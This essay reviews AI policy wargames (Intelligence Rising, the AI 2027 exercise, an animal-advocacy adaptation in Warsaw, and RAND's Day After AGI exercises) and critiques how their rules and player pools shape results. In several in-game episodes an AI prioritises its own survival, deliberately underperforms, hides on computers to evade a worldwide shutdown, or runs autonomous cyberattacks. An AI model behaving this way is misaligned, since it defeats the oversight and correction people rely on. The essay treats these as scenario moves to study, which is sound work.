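Gruetzemacher and colleagues openly acknowledge most of these problems. The three facilitators helped design the game, ran it, supplied the recollections and wrote the article. They are similar in age, gender and academic affiliation. They also exchanged lessons between games, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent observers would be.

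The players were not representative of the people who make decisions about AI, or of any wider population. Most groups heard about the game by word of mouth, often in circles interested in AI risk. All five conference games took place at events of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do as much good as possible and often worry about AI. However, at least 39 games included people who worked in AI development or governance, or were training to do so, which should have made some moves more realistic.

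Expertise in AI does not make someone good at playing a foreign government. Players were mainly from the United States and Europe, and none of the in-person games took place in China. The facilitators report that China's players took safety at least as seriously as the US team, but this is evidence about how Western players imagine China. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that players were more comfortable in Western roles, though not necessarily more accurate in them. Even US citizens struggled to switch from playing a Democratic president to playing a Republican one. This weakens the evidence for another pattern in the study, that a change from a Democratic to a Republican president usually disrupted earlier agreements. Gruetzemacher told Axios that who holds power in the United States is one of the game's biggest variables, so players' difficulty with this role could affect much of what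 happens in a game.

Some of the patterns come from the game's rules. The designers set up the game so that companies would race ahead and create problems unless governments acted early, so it is not surprising that companies did race ahead. The players' contribution was that their governments rarely managed to act early, though they had only half-hour turns and two actions in which to do it. Nationalisation was rarer in the United States partly because the facilitator made it harder there. The US team might have to pass a dice roll representing opposition in Congress or a legal challenge from the company. These are reasonable assumptions about American politics, but the game's results are not evidence for them because they were built into it.

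The victory conditions matter most for the finding that no team delayed deployment. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe the game as implicitly zero-sum, meaning that one team's gain is another's loss. A team that waits in the last turn may lose, while the players face no real consequences if their AI turns out to be unsafe. A real chief executive would have more to fear from a disaster and perhaps more time to wait. Still, it is somewhat worrying that no team held back, because many of these players already cared about AI safety and the facilitator reminded them of the risk before they rolled the dice. A version in which all the teams could win together would help show whether the scoring caused this result.

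The national blocs are better evidence because no rule required them and the facilitator had presented the teams as separate. But they might reflect a common belief among players that Chinese companies do what their government wants.

The designers also made AI progress faster in the game than they expected it to be in reality, partly to challenge players' assumptions. By 2024 they thought the game's pace had been surprisingly accurate. Their choice of companies was less successful. The game focused on large companies such as Alphabet and Microsoft and included start-ups only as outside shocks, but small start-ups developed many of the most innovative products.

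These weaknesses would matter less if the game were used only for teaching, its main purpose. The facilitators thought that players came to see very large changes from AI as possible and became humbler about their own plans. CSER has surveyed participants before and after games and promised to publish the results. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also mention a separate study with surveys and interviews. Until there are results to compare with the facilitators' impressions, it is uncertain how much players learn or how long they remember it.

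### The public as a dice roll

Nobody in the standard game plays a union, a charity, a newspaper or a voter. The public appears mainly as pressure on the four teams. A dice roll every second turn represents voters, and the facilitator adjusts it for factors such as unemployment, unrest, the state of the economy and foreign interference. Teams spend soft power to try to shape public opinion. Researchers are represented as points of talent that an employer allocates and a rival can poach, although real researchers can also resign or protest.

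In the game with the Singapore Agreement, Alphabet's breach of the treaty led to protests on the left and the right, riots and terrorism, and helped the new president win. The public therefore affected events, but no player represented the protesters, so they could not tell the US team what would have satisfied them or offer to call off the protests if the team stopped Alphabet.

The designers had tried including other actors in the free-form games, but teams that neither had advanced AI research nor governed it "had very limited available actions" and tended not to change the outcome much. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think a larger wargame with many more actors would probably be wise, but that the additional actors might make little difference. In 2020, Avin and colleagues had already listed the focus on powerful actors as a shortcoming and noted that other role-plays had successfully represented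 marginalised people.

In the free-form games, an advocacy group's campaign worked only if the facilitator thought it would, so the result is not strong evidence that civil society has little influence. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also do not report how many games included civil society teams or what those teams tried to do.

The structured game cannot settle the matter, because nobody in it can organise a strike at an AI company, leak its safety tests or sue it. AI became the decisive issue in a US presidential election in only a few games, and only at the end. This doesn't show how much influence elections would have either, because the facilitator and the dice determined how voters behaved.

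This limitation affects the facilitators' own advice. After years of running the game, they concluded that information and lobbying are not enough to change how companies and governments develop AI. Reformers would have to change the incentives, and the most important task may be finding out what influences these actors. Voters, employees, courts and the press are candidates, but the game leaves nearly all of them to the facilitator.

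*AGI development role playing game*, a post by one player, adapts Intelligence Rising by giving the AI alignment community a team alongside the two governments, Tencent and Alphabet. Like the other teams, it has its own goals, weaknesses and resources to spend.

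## The AI 2027 tabletop exercise and its adaptation by animal advocates

The exercise run by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts the future of AI, also has a player for the people who work on AI safety and another for the AI itself. The nonprofit's director, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work on scenario planning at OpenAI. Its *AI 2027* (2025) is a scenario in which a fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses its AI models to speed up its own research until the models surpass people at every task by the end of 2027. The scenario has two endings, one in which the race with China continues and one in which development slows down. In the exercise, people play the main characters and may reach a different ending.

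Kokotajlo ran the game at a conference in November 2024, before the scenario was published, and about 25 exercises informed what he and his colleagues wrote. A game that ends like the scenario is weak evidence for it, because earlier games helped shape the story that later players start from.

### Four hours and a fixed clock

The exercise takes four hours and works for 8 to 14 people, according to the AI Futures Project's *About Us*, which reports more than 30 runs. Players have included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff and journalists.

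Play starts in April 2027. An American company has just built a superhuman coder, an AI that programs better than the best human programmers, and China has stolen the model's weights and is running its own copy. The organisers chose this moment because they don't consider their forecast anywhere near robust beyond it. They also think major governments are unlikely to intervene earlier.

In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Steven Adler describes a game with a dozen players. Those playing the US president and the president's chief of staff sat opposite him. Each round lasted 30 minutes and represented a few months, during which AI improved at the scenario's pace. The players decided what their characters did, and a facilitator from the AI Futures Project guided the game.

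Unlike in Intelligence Rising, the technology arrives on schedule unless the players stop it. This leaves more time for politics, but the game can't show whether AI will progress that fast. The schedule also favours actors who can move quickly. A president can sign an order within a round, whereas a court case, an election or a mass campaign might need several, and by then AI has changed the situation.

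So far, the game's timeline has been too fast. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that real events were moving about 65% as fast as those in AI 2027, so two months in the game would equal about three in reality. He gave even odds that by mid-2028 a leading company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI to write software. His colleague Eli Lifland's date was mid-2030. Both had recently moved their forecasts earlier, so the forecasts might still be too late. But an extra year or more before the game's starting point would matter a lot to a legislature or a protest movement.

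### A person playing the AI

Adler played the AI. He first rolled dice to determine its values, and got an AI that was not evil but would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity. He points out that the AI soon becomes smarter than he is, so his plans were probably worse than a real superintelligence's would be. A facilitator can compensate by letting the AI succeed at things its player could not plan in detail, but much of the game then depends on how powerful the facilitator thinks such an AI would be.

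Mowshowitz (2024) writes in *AI #92* that the outcome of one of the two games at the November 2024 conference depended heavily on when the AI became superhumanly persuasive. Another player wrote in 2026 that AIs might be less persuasive in real life than in these games.

Dice rolls can affect the outcome more than the human players' decisions do. Mowshowitz played Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, until Altman lost a power struggle on a die roll, and then played Elon Musk. The game ended well only because the initial roll had given the AI almost ideal moral values. The players agreed on a pause near the end, but Mowshowitz thought it was too loose to have worked against a misaligned AI. The ending is therefore a poor measure of how well the humans played. Organisers could record the players' decisions and work out how the game would have ended with each of the other possible sets of values.

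The benefit of separate players is clearer in another episode from that game, in which OpenAI's side tried to take its concerns about alignment to the president, but the president's player was busy with geopolitics and did not respond. Someone writing a scenario alone could have thought of this, but in the game it happened because two people had different priorities in the same half hour.

People who play the AI also make moves the other players don't expect. In one game, all the AIs were misaligned and refused to build more capable successors because they doubted they could control them. In another, the Western AI had good values but horrified its allies by announcing that it was underperforming on purpose. Its player explained afterwards that the AI had wanted a smooth transition. Participants told these stories because they were unusual, so such moves may be rare.

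When one player controls the AI, it is usually a single actor, although companies run enormous numbers of copies with different instructions. In one 2026 game, the AI's player had copies with different instructions come into conflict. Someone who had only read about the game objected that a handful of AI factions would still be too few. A person involved in the game replied that the five largest factions had controlled about 90% of the computing power, so the smaller ones could cause trouble but had little effect on the outcome.

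### One seat for the safety community

Adler describes the man on his left as the AI safety ecosystem, "but embodied in a single person". The real ecosystem includes safety teams inside AI companies, academics, independent testers, research charities and campaigners. They have different employers and often disagree about what should happen.

The AI Futures Project's newer scenario, *AI 2040* (2026), recommends that the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. Readers disagreed widely about it, and some of the sharpest objections came from people who were at least as worried about AI as the project was. One of them wanted to ban new models and restrict what researchers may publish. A defender of the plan replied that such restrictions would make it harder for the public to assess the risks. Another supporter of a slowdown preferred to limit the supply of computing power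 and worry less about research on algorithms.

A single player representing the safety community can settle this argument in a few seconds, which makes the community more decisive in the game than it really is. It is also less capable, because one person can take part in only one conversation at a time. The US government had at least two players in Adler's game, so one could negotiate with China while the other listened to a company, and a lobbyist who failed to persuade the president could try the chief of staff.

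When one person speaks for all the researchers, the other players also lose the ability to choose which researchers to listen to. A real developer that wants to release a model can usually find a respected researcher who thinks it is safe, and a real government can choose advisers who agree with it.

Designers have particular trouble deciding who should control the safety staff inside companies, because that choice determines whether anyone can blow the whistle. In Mowshowitz's game, OpenAI's alignment team belonged to the company, and he decided how far to listen to it (he mostly gave the team what it insisted on). If the player for the safety community controlled those employees instead, they could resign together or leak test results.

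One seat is better than none because somebody can at least object, but a seat does not provide influence by itself. In Mowshowitz's game, the player for NATO and other US allies kept joking that those countries had made themselves mostly irrelevant, even though they have armies and large budgets.

Adding players doesn't solve this either if they have nothing to do. In an early test of The Endgame, a separate game by D. Scott Phoenix for about 40 people, three players represented the public. They spent two rounds complaining and then tried to launch a coup against the US government. An easy improvement would be to split the safety community between two players with conflicting instructions, one representing researchers inside the companies and the other representing campaigners outside them.

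### Changing one government and leaving the others alone

In 2026, one player compared two variants of the exercise. In the first, the US government was much more worried about AI, and more competent, than the player expected a real administration to be. It led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. In the second, called "Optimal China", the Chinese government was similarly worried and competent, and considered both human extinction and American dominance through AI unacceptable. The AI companies, the safety community and Europe behaved as their players expected them to in reality. China could not get a pause, and the AIs won easily.

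The player attributes this to the two countries' very different prospects without a deal. The United States was ahead and would probably win the race, at some risk of losing control of its AI. China was therefore happy to accept almost any agreement that gave it a share of the future. It made a counterproposal, but even economic partners such as Brazil would not support it because they were afraid to oppose the United States. In the second game, when only China was worried, it had nothing to offer an American government that did not mind the risk.

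The starting position explains a lot of this. In the AI 2027 scenario, China has only about 12% of the world's AI computing power, and "Optimal China" began about nine months before superintelligence, which left little time to catch up. The result also depended on how well someone played China, and Kokotajlo thought a more aggressive approach was possible.

Comparing the two games works like an experiment that changes one factor and keeps the rest the same. If everyone else behaves as usual, a difference in the outcome should come from which government is careful. Ordinary games can't show this because all the actors' attitudes may vary at once. A complete experiment would have four versions: neither government is careful, only the American one is, only the Chinese one is, or both are. The last would show whether a careful China adds anything once the United States is careful.

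However, this comparison rests on one game of each kind, and the games differed in more than the governments' attitudes. The AI's values came from a random draw, different people may have played the main roles, and anyone who played twice had learned from the first game. If the humans had an even chance of winning regardless of which government was careful, a win in the first game and a loss in the second would still happen a quarter of the time.

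Organisers could fix the AI's values in advance, rotate the players between roles and play each version about ten times, the number of sessions Armstrong recommends for a forecast. For now, the player's explanation is more useful than the two results. Readers can check the player's claim about bargaining power against how much computing power each country has and how much other countries depend on the United States.

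Another run suggests that stopping AI development is not always enough. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* describes a game in Washington, based on AI 2027, whose players included current or former government officials. After the AI openly went rogue, the players took a few months of game time to shut it down worldwide, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers. The players largely agreed that it would probably outmanoeuvre everyone in the end, so they counted the game as a loss without playing that part out. A group less worried about AI might have reached a different verdict.

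Semafor reported in July 2026 that the AI Futures Project was advocating a temporary, cooperative pause of frontier research by the United States and China. The group's facilitators have to judge whether a pause holds in the game, and outsiders would find it hard to check their rulings, though the group's position doesn't mean that the facilitators favour pauses in play. In *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame* (2025), the organisation looked for a developer to build a version in which language models could play the other characters, with the eventual goal of reaching millions of people. One reader had found very little about how the existing exercise works and asked where to find a description.

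The same kind of comparison would be a good way to study civil society. Governments and companies would behave as expected in every game, but in half of them the safety community would have united leaders, plenty of money and a plan. If the endings barely differed, that would be better evidence of civil society's weakness than a designer's decision to leave it out.

### Animal advocates in Warsaw

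In September 2025, 19 leaders of the animal movement met in Warsaw to play a wargame about advanced AI and farming. Sentient Futures, a group that works for the welfare of all sentient beings, organised the game to test whether advocates' current strategies would survive fast AI progress and international tension. The group had first run the AI 2027 exercise unchanged to learn the mechanics, then written a scenario about animals for a conference and revised the game again for Warsaw.

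The participants played governments, AI companies, meat producers, alternative-protein companies, animal advocates, funders and the media. The exercise had four rounds and lasted three hours. Welfare groups, which seek better conditions for farmed animals, could act separately from rights groups, which oppose farming animals at all.

The game's scenario began in January 2029, with a Vance administration in the United States. China was introducing Golden Wing, an AI system for managing caged-chicken farms, at home and in parts of Africa. After the second round, the organisers announced that American companies had developed AGI.

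The advocates began with familiar methods. They ran large campaigns against Golden Wing in several African regions, but the chicken was cheap and easy to buy, and consumers hardly reacted. An undercover investigation in China also failed. The EU achieved more by blocking the chicken on regulatory grounds, because China then offered a cage-free version to enter the European market.

Rights groups also persuaded vegan employees at a major AI company to strike over the use of its technology in animal farming. The strike worked briefly, but once AGI existed, the company could replace the strikers, and the US government ordered it to fire them. Meanwhile, welfare groups and meat producers started to define measures of animal welfare that AI-managed farms could monitor. No law or retailer required anyone to use these measures, and the work stalled as advocates went back to opposing the industry.

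In the game, some employees of AI companies who cared about animals became extremely rich and gave the movement hundreds of millions, partly because animal funders had built relationships with them early on. Then the US government, largely at the urging of meat-industry lobbyists, became concerned about advocacy's effect on the economy. Some advocacy groups and foundations lost their nonprofit status or had it frozen, and major funders paused their support for rights groups. One frustrated donor tried to assassinate the president. Welfare and rights groups had formed a coalition early in the game, and it became essential once the funding broke down.

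Funders could drop the rights groups while keeping the welfare groups, and a coalition could form, only because the animal movement was represented by separate players instead of one.

Animals may have gained the most from policies that governments adopted for other reasons. In the first round, the United States banned cultivated meat, which is grown from animal cells, and this froze adoption there. Alternative proteins gained ground in most other places, as governments worried about war and food supplies came to treat them as strategic infrastructure. The Chinese government considered a wartime switch from pork to chicken, which needs less feed, but met resistance from people attached to pork. This raised the question of whether advocates should encourage people to keep eating pork, since chickens are much smaller than pigs and far more of them must be killed to replace the same amount of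 meat.

By the end, a short-lived agreement to pause AI had collapsed, China was stockpiling food and the players seemed to be heading for a third world war.

### What defeated the advocates?

Sentient Futures concluded that moves by the great powers and shocks to food security repeatedly overrode animal welfare, and that public pressure took too long to work. It advises advocates to build relationships with AI companies, prepare for sudden large donations and connect their cause to food security.

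The organisers' explanation fits some of the failures better than others. The African campaigns failed because of low prices, and industry lobbying was behind much of the attack on nonprofits. Advocates already face both problems without a race between the United States and China. The explanation fits the strike better, but the strike collapsed because of an announcement that the organisers had scheduled. The organisers also had to assume that AGI could replace the strikers almost immediately.

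The race was partly built into the game, because Sentient Futures adapted an exercise about American and Chinese competition, then wrote a scenario around a Chinese farming programme that was expanding abroad. Sentient Futures reports that all its runs ended with the two countries escalating, but the runs used similar scripts, so they aren't independent evidence. Intelligence Rising also tends to produce a race, and its designers intended it to. However, only a few of the AI Futures Project's own games have ended in a world war, so the format doesn't make one inevitable. The players' choices in Warsaw probably also contributed to the race there.

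One participant also called the animal groups "woefully underprepared" and was not sure that anyone had worked out a proper strategy. If no one had, the game tested improvised tactics rather than the best plans the movement could make. The other players were improvising too, but improvising is less of a handicap for a government, which can act by issuing an order, than for a campaign, which depends on work done beforehand. Each round lasted about 45 minutes, so a slow strategy might also have failed because the game was short.

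The choice of players may matter just as much. All 19 were leaders in the animal movement, so advocates played the governments that froze nonprofits and the companies that lobbied against them. Sentient Futures assigned roles by expertise, which should have made the play more realistic, but the game still mainly shows what advocates expect their opponents to do. An agriculture ministry official might have been less hostile to advocates, or might not have thought about them at all.

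Sentient Futures does not present the results as a prediction, and it describes its starting forecast as amateur. If it ran the game again, it would force players to spend more of their actions on animals and fewer on the AI race. This would give the advocates more to do, but a game that forces governments to pay attention to animals cannot test the main conclusion, that great-power politics would make them ignore the subject.

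It would be better to leave the governments free and vary the two suspected causes. Some groups of advocates would prepare a strategy and others would not, and both kinds would play with and without a race between the great powers. If preparation helped only when there was no race, the organisers' explanation would look right. If prepared advocates did well in both settings, the Warsaw result would mostly reflect the lack of a plan among the advocates there.

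Until someone runs such games, a narrower lesson seems justified. The advocates relied on things that others could take away within a single round, such as their nonprofit status and employees whom a company could not yet replace. An organisation can check how much it depends on either without knowing whether an AI race will happen.

Follow-up work has moved away from relying on one scenario. *Input needed* is a call for ideas about how the animal movement could adapt to AGI. Volunteers from Sentient Futures' project incubator were to evaluate each idea against diverse AGI scenarios, and the most promising ideas were to become pilot programmes by mid-2026.

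## RAND's Day After AGI exercises, from the cabinet room to business and civil society

RAND, whose staff were already playing the roles of governments in the 1950s, has run its AI exercises with many scenarios and many groups of people. Rich Girven, who works on the exercises, reported in autumn 2025 that his team had run nine scenarios 52 times in about a year, for more than 1,400 player hours. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* puts the number of simulations in the hundreds.

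In the usual version, players act as a committee of senior officials advising the US president. They discuss companies, foreign governments and the public, but no player represents these groups. RAND has also run exercises in which players act as business and civil society leaders. Comparing the two versions should help show what officials miss when they meet alone, although RAND also changed other parts of the exercise.

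### Two hours, two turns

RAND calls the series Infinite Potential and based it on an older RAND method called the Day After. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes it most fully. Between 10 and 16 people meet a facilitator for two hours, without preparation. They play the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, in which the heads of departments such as State and the Treasury agree on advice for the president. The facilitator plays the national security advisor, who convenes the meeting.

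In the first turn, an expert briefs the group on a crisis, using invented intelligence reports and public information. Participants can question the expert. They then discuss what the government should aim for, which of their imaginary staffs' options they prefer, and what might follow. In the second turn, the expert returns with news that is usually worse, and the group discusses how to respond. At the end, the facilitator asks them to reconsider their first response. Some groups also work backwards from the crisis to find what could have prevented it.

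The crisis takes place 12 to 18 months in the future. Participants assume that politics and technology have hardly changed unless the scenario specifies otherwise, so they don't have to learn about an unfamiliar world. The role-play is also light. For example, someone playing the Treasury secretary represents the Treasury's interests, but may depart from them and need not imitate any real secretary.

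RAND writes the second turn in advance, so it does not depend on what the group recommended in the first. For example, if a group tells power companies to disconnect their control systems, power plants are no safer at the start of the second turn. Under NATO's definition, this is a tabletop exercise, not a wargame, though RAND also uses the word "games". All groups face the same two problems, which makes their answers easy to compare, but the groups never find out whether their recommendations would have worked.

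Everyone at the table also works for the same government, so they argue but do not have to reach a deal with an opponent. The closest of Green's test cases is Panalba, the drug company's board meeting, which was the one conflict where game theorists forecast better than role-players. Green's results therefore give little reason to treat a Day After discussion as a forecast. Girven describes RAND's aim as to improve preparedness rather than to predict events.

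### From notes to an after-action report

The light format follows from an argument about how governments will deal with AGI. Smith and colleagues think AGI's effects are too uncertain for the United States to handle mainly through laws passed in advance, and that policy will more likely develop in response to crises. A government can still prepare for crises without knowing which ones will come. Since nobody knows whose experience will matter, the team wanted to hear from many kinds of people. Senior officials are also more likely to have two hours free than two days.

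During each run, a notetaker looks for the judgements that participants' recommendations depended on, the capabilities they wished the government had, and the playbooks (prepared response plans) they wanted written. If participants cannot agree on whether to disconnect a city's hospitals from the internet, for example, the notes might record that they disagreed about how exposed hospitals are, and that they wanted backup systems and a plan for switching to them. RAND analysts watch several runs of the same scenario, then compare the notes and write an after-action report.

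The notetakers record needs that the discussion implies as well as those that participants state, which leaves a lot to the analysts' judgement. The argument about hospitals could equally imply a need for clearer legal powers. The procedure is also bound to produce a list of things to build. Unlike the teams in Intelligence Rising, participants do not have to choose among them on a fixed budget, so a long list shows what officials would like but not what they would give up for it.

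These reports are more precise than the study of Intelligence Rising about how often findings arose. For many findings, Smith and colleagues state whether the point came up in all the runs, in two or in only one.

### A cyberattack without a culprit

RAND ran the Robot Insurgency scenario four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. It opens with a huge cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the systems that control water and power. The attack kills 26 people in Los Angeles, causes disruption across the United States and resembles attacks in other countries. Nobody knows who is behind it. A week later, in the second turn, the committee learns that AI agents acting on their own carried it out. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take over factories, and their motives are unknown.

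In the first turn, participants' advice depended on who they thought was responsible for the attack. If it was China, they considered it an act of war and wanted an assertive response, including steps to forestall a Chinese move in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad international coalition that included China. If an AI had acted on its own, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks before the AI spread. Mobilising against China would make it hard to get China's help, so participants in all four runs wanted the government to invest in tracing AI-enabled attacks quickly.

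Attribution was important partly because the designers withheld the culprit's identity and made that uncertainty one of the decisions for the first turn. The incompatibility of the responses is more informative, since it meant that the committee could not start with a bit of each. Participants also suggested measures that would be worthwhile whoever was responsible: strengthening the cyber defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. These suggestions are probably the most useful result, because they can be followed without knowing who the culprit is.

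All four groups wanted to shut down the infected machines selectively, but doubted that the government could. They didn't know which systems were most vulnerable, and fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's standard list of critical sectors. The prospect of further attacks made them more willing to take aggressive and disruptive action. After learning about the AI agents, every group wanted to strike back at them but didn't know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. Every group also wanted a back channel to China for dealing with rogue AI, set up well before any crisis.

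Only one of the four groups noticed that the AI agents would probably have compromised the communication networks that the government needed to coordinate its response. If RAND had run the scenario just once, it would have had a three in four chance of missing this risk, which is a good argument for a format it can repeat cheaply.

Current or former officials took 17 of the 50 places across the four runs, including seven filled by people who had served at the level of principal. Analysts from RAND and elsewhere took the other 33. The mix varied widely: nine of the 12 participants in the third run were junior analysts, while all 11 in the fourth were current or former officials. A conclusion that all four groups reached is therefore unlikely to reflect just one type of participant, although they all heard similar briefings and chose from similar options. RAND deliberately mixed AI specialists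 with other policymakers, but it looked for people who worked on AI policy, had shown an interest in it or came from agencies that AGI might affect. A real committee might therefore need longer to grasp what was happening.

Smith and colleagues suggest running the scenario again with some of the wishes granted, for example by letting participants trace the attack quickly. This would test how useful the items on the list are. If participants who knew the culprit still could not agree on a response, faster attribution would help less than the first four groups thought.

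### A Chinese programme, an American claim and a virus

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes an exercise about a race to AGI. The committee first learns that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American AI company reports that it has passed a performance threshold it considers AGI and asks the government for direct support.

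Over six runs, participants had to judge whether to believe the Chinese schedule and the American company. They often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulation, and identified ways to give AI developers access to sensitive or even classified data. Those who worried most about falling behind China wanted to slow China down or speed up American companies, while participants more concerned about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with China. Participants who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured faster action, which would mean bypassing the government's normal procedures.

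A company that wants public money has an obvious reason to call its product AGI. Participants could question the expert who briefed them, but they could not ask the company's chief executive for the test results or bargain over what the public would get in return. The scenario was therefore better for learning how officials divide over AGI than what deal they would make.

A third scenario is about a pandemic. Somebody accidentally releases a virus created with AI, and several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen et al., 2026) reports on ten exercises in which 119 officials, analysts and subject experts took part. Their highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. They disagreed over whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them, and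 over how much scientific and commercial progress to sacrifice for security. AI companies and laboratories would have had a great deal to contribute to the second argument.

### FlowGPT in Germany, the Netherlands and France

RAND Europe worked with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, to run the format with three other governments. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) covers one session each in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each session, 15 to 20 senior officials played members of the Cabinet.

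The scenario is about FlowGPT, a fictional frontier model whose developer has public backing and state funding. Criminals are using the model for large-scale cyberattacks. The ministers have some leverage over the developer because they fund it, but acting against it would mean admitting that they failed to govern it and damaging a company they regard as a national asset. In the second turn, a competitor's open-weight model appears that is just as capable and has few safeguards. Anyone can download and run it, so criminals can switch to it, and the ministers' leverage over FlowGPT's developer is now of little use.

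The officials had no reliable way to assess FlowGPT's risks themselves and relied on what its developer volunteered, which might well be biased. They wanted the state to have its own technical experts, and thought it could use public funding and purchasing to get more information from developers. They also spent time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis, and concluded that governments should agree on thresholds for one beforehand. They found specific advice to the people most exposed more useful than a general alert.

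The designers wrote the dependence on the developer into the scenario, a realistic premise given that Anthropic declined to submit a model to a British institute for testing in September 2026. But the exercise can't show how a developer would respond to a threat to its funding. It might hand over everything, hire lawyers or move its headquarters to another country, and a minister would want to know which before making the threat. With one session per country, the exercise also can't distinguish national differences from differences between groups.

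### What officials assume about everyone else

In all of these exercises, companies and the public affect the crisis but make no decisions in it. The scenario sets some of their behaviour, such as a company's request for help or a competitor's release. The officials assume the rest whenever they recommend something that works only if others cooperate.

In Robot Insurgency, the government would need the companies that make and operate the dangerous machines, some of which are abroad, to help shut them down. It would also need information from the owners of affected networks to learn what the AI agents were doing. Many participants pointed out that most AI talent works in the private sector, so the government might also need AI companies' help to analyse the agents. The officials recognised these needs and recommended partnerships. But nobody in the room could speak for a manufacturer and say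 whether it would disable a million customers' cars at the White House's request, or would first want a court order and a promise to cover its losses.

The assumptions could be wrong in either direction. Companies might resist, or they might shut down their own systems before the committee met, in which case the officials would have spent much of the first turn debating a decision the companies had already made.

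The public received less attention, and participants chose to discuss how it would react in only two of the four runs Smith and colleagues describe. In the first turn, they mainly wanted to prevent a panic that would interfere with their plans. In the second turn, some thought that civilians should help, perhaps even by destroying dangerous machines, while others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment needed for the recovery. They never settled this, but agreed that the government needed a communication strategy. The discussion treated the public largely as a risk to manage. A representative of water company workers might have pointed out that her members would have to run the pumps by hand, and asked who would protect them.

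### Business and civil society take the roles

Society Speaks' *الإمكانيات اللامحدودة* (2026), a discussion page whose Arabic title means "Infinite Potential", briefly describes RAND's Business and Civil Society exercises. Players took the roles of business and civil society leaders, rather than cabinet members, and dealt with problems caused by AI.

*Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Shenk, Girven and colleagues, 2026) combines this scenario with another, Economic Crisis, for a total of 26 games between April 2025 and May 2026. The participants came from government, business and civil society, so some may have had roles close to their own jobs, while others had to guess how someone in their role would act. The difference matters because an analyst playing a union official may not know as well as a real one what union members would put up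 with.

The most obvious change from Robot Insurgency is the shift in subject to economic disruption. Players in nearly every game warned that AGI could very quickly put entire categories of workers out of a job and overwhelm existing safety nets. Shenk, Girven and colleagues conclude that the disruption could outpace every tool the government has. The players were trying to manage a period in which the economy might become unstable and people might stop seeing their institutions as legitimate.

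Agreement across so many games is less impressive than it sounds, because RAND designed both scenarios around economic disruption and players were therefore very likely to discuss lost jobs. The warning also reflects the players' expectations, which are weak evidence of how fast companies would actually replace workers. Exercises like these are better suited to a narrower question, such as what an employer, a union and a charity would each do in the first month after a large layoff, and whether their plans would conflict.

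### Three roles for nongovernmental actors

In the June 2026 report *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*, Cibralic, Predd and Girven go further into what such organisations could do. They start from the view that governments alone are unlikely to manage the risks of advanced AI in time, because private companies do most of the frontier work and the technology changes faster than regulation. They reviewed earlier literature, interviewed people in business and civil society, and observed five RAND tabletop exercises. From these they derived three roles, considering only actions feasible under existing laws and market conditions.

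The first role is to manage risks while developing and using AI. Frontier developers, cloud providers and companies that use AI for high-risk purposes could have separate risk teams, formal ways for staff to escalate concerns, and written safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough. Smaller businesses could start by naming an executive responsible for AI, listing where they use it, sorting those uses by risk and making sure that a person can override important decisions.

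The second role is to give developers a commercial reason to prioritize safety. Large customers, investors, insurers and industry groups could require safety in their contracts and checks, which would reward careful developers and help spread common standards.

The third is to support social stability and public trust. Employers, charities, unions, professional bodies and community organisations could plan for job losses, pay for retraining, help local communities withstand shocks and provide credible information about AI.

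The FlowGPT scenario shows how the roles might fit together. An engineer at the developer notices the criminals early and has a formal way to alert the board. An insurer refuses to cover hospitals that use the model without extra safeguards, so the hospitals pressure the developer. A nurses' association tells its members how to work when the computers fail. None of this requires a Cabinet decision, and some of it could happen before the Cabinet meets.

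However, a safety case is still the developer's own account of its risks, the kind of account that the officials in the FlowGPT sessions found inadequate. Insurers and customers can demand better evidence, but many of them would find it as hard to check as a ministry would. The first two roles would work much better if somebody independent could test the models.

*Beyond Regulation*, from ISDUS, a sustainable development institute in Virginia, makes a broader objection to relying on companies. It agrees with RAND that governments are too slow, but argues that RAND's recommendations depend too much on voluntary action and on businesses that merely use AI. It compares this to giving car buyers a blueprint for making their own seatbelts. The objection to voluntary action is fair, since a developer could ignore the advice without breaking any law. The objection about users is weaker, because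 Cibralic and colleagues ask the most of frontier developers, cloud providers and high-risk users, and an insurer's refusal of cover costs a company money whatever its intentions. ISDUS would prefer to make developers legally liable, and to have chip designers, cloud companies and leading AI developers deny computing power to anyone who does not meet their standards. Legal liability would require action from the governments that both RAND and ISDUS consider too slow, and denying computing power would still depend on companies volunteering to turn away customers.

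A further problem is that all three roles are cooperative. In them, unions and community groups help society adapt to AI, but unions also strike, and advocacy groups sue companies and organise boycotts. In the Warsaw game, animal advocates used a strike and hostile campaigns, with little success. An organisation that believes a company is endangering the public may see no reason to support stability, and an exercise designed only to find ways civil society can help will not show when it would obstruct.

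### Actors, scenario or question?

The exercises with officials produced lists of things for the government to build, while the work on business and civil society produced things that others could do without the government. RAND changed the roles, the crisis and the question at the same time, so the difference may not be due to the players.

The choice of crisis affects what participants discuss. Job losses came up in nearly all of the 26 economic games but were not among the seven key issues that emerged from Robot Insurgency, where participants were dealing with a cyberattack.

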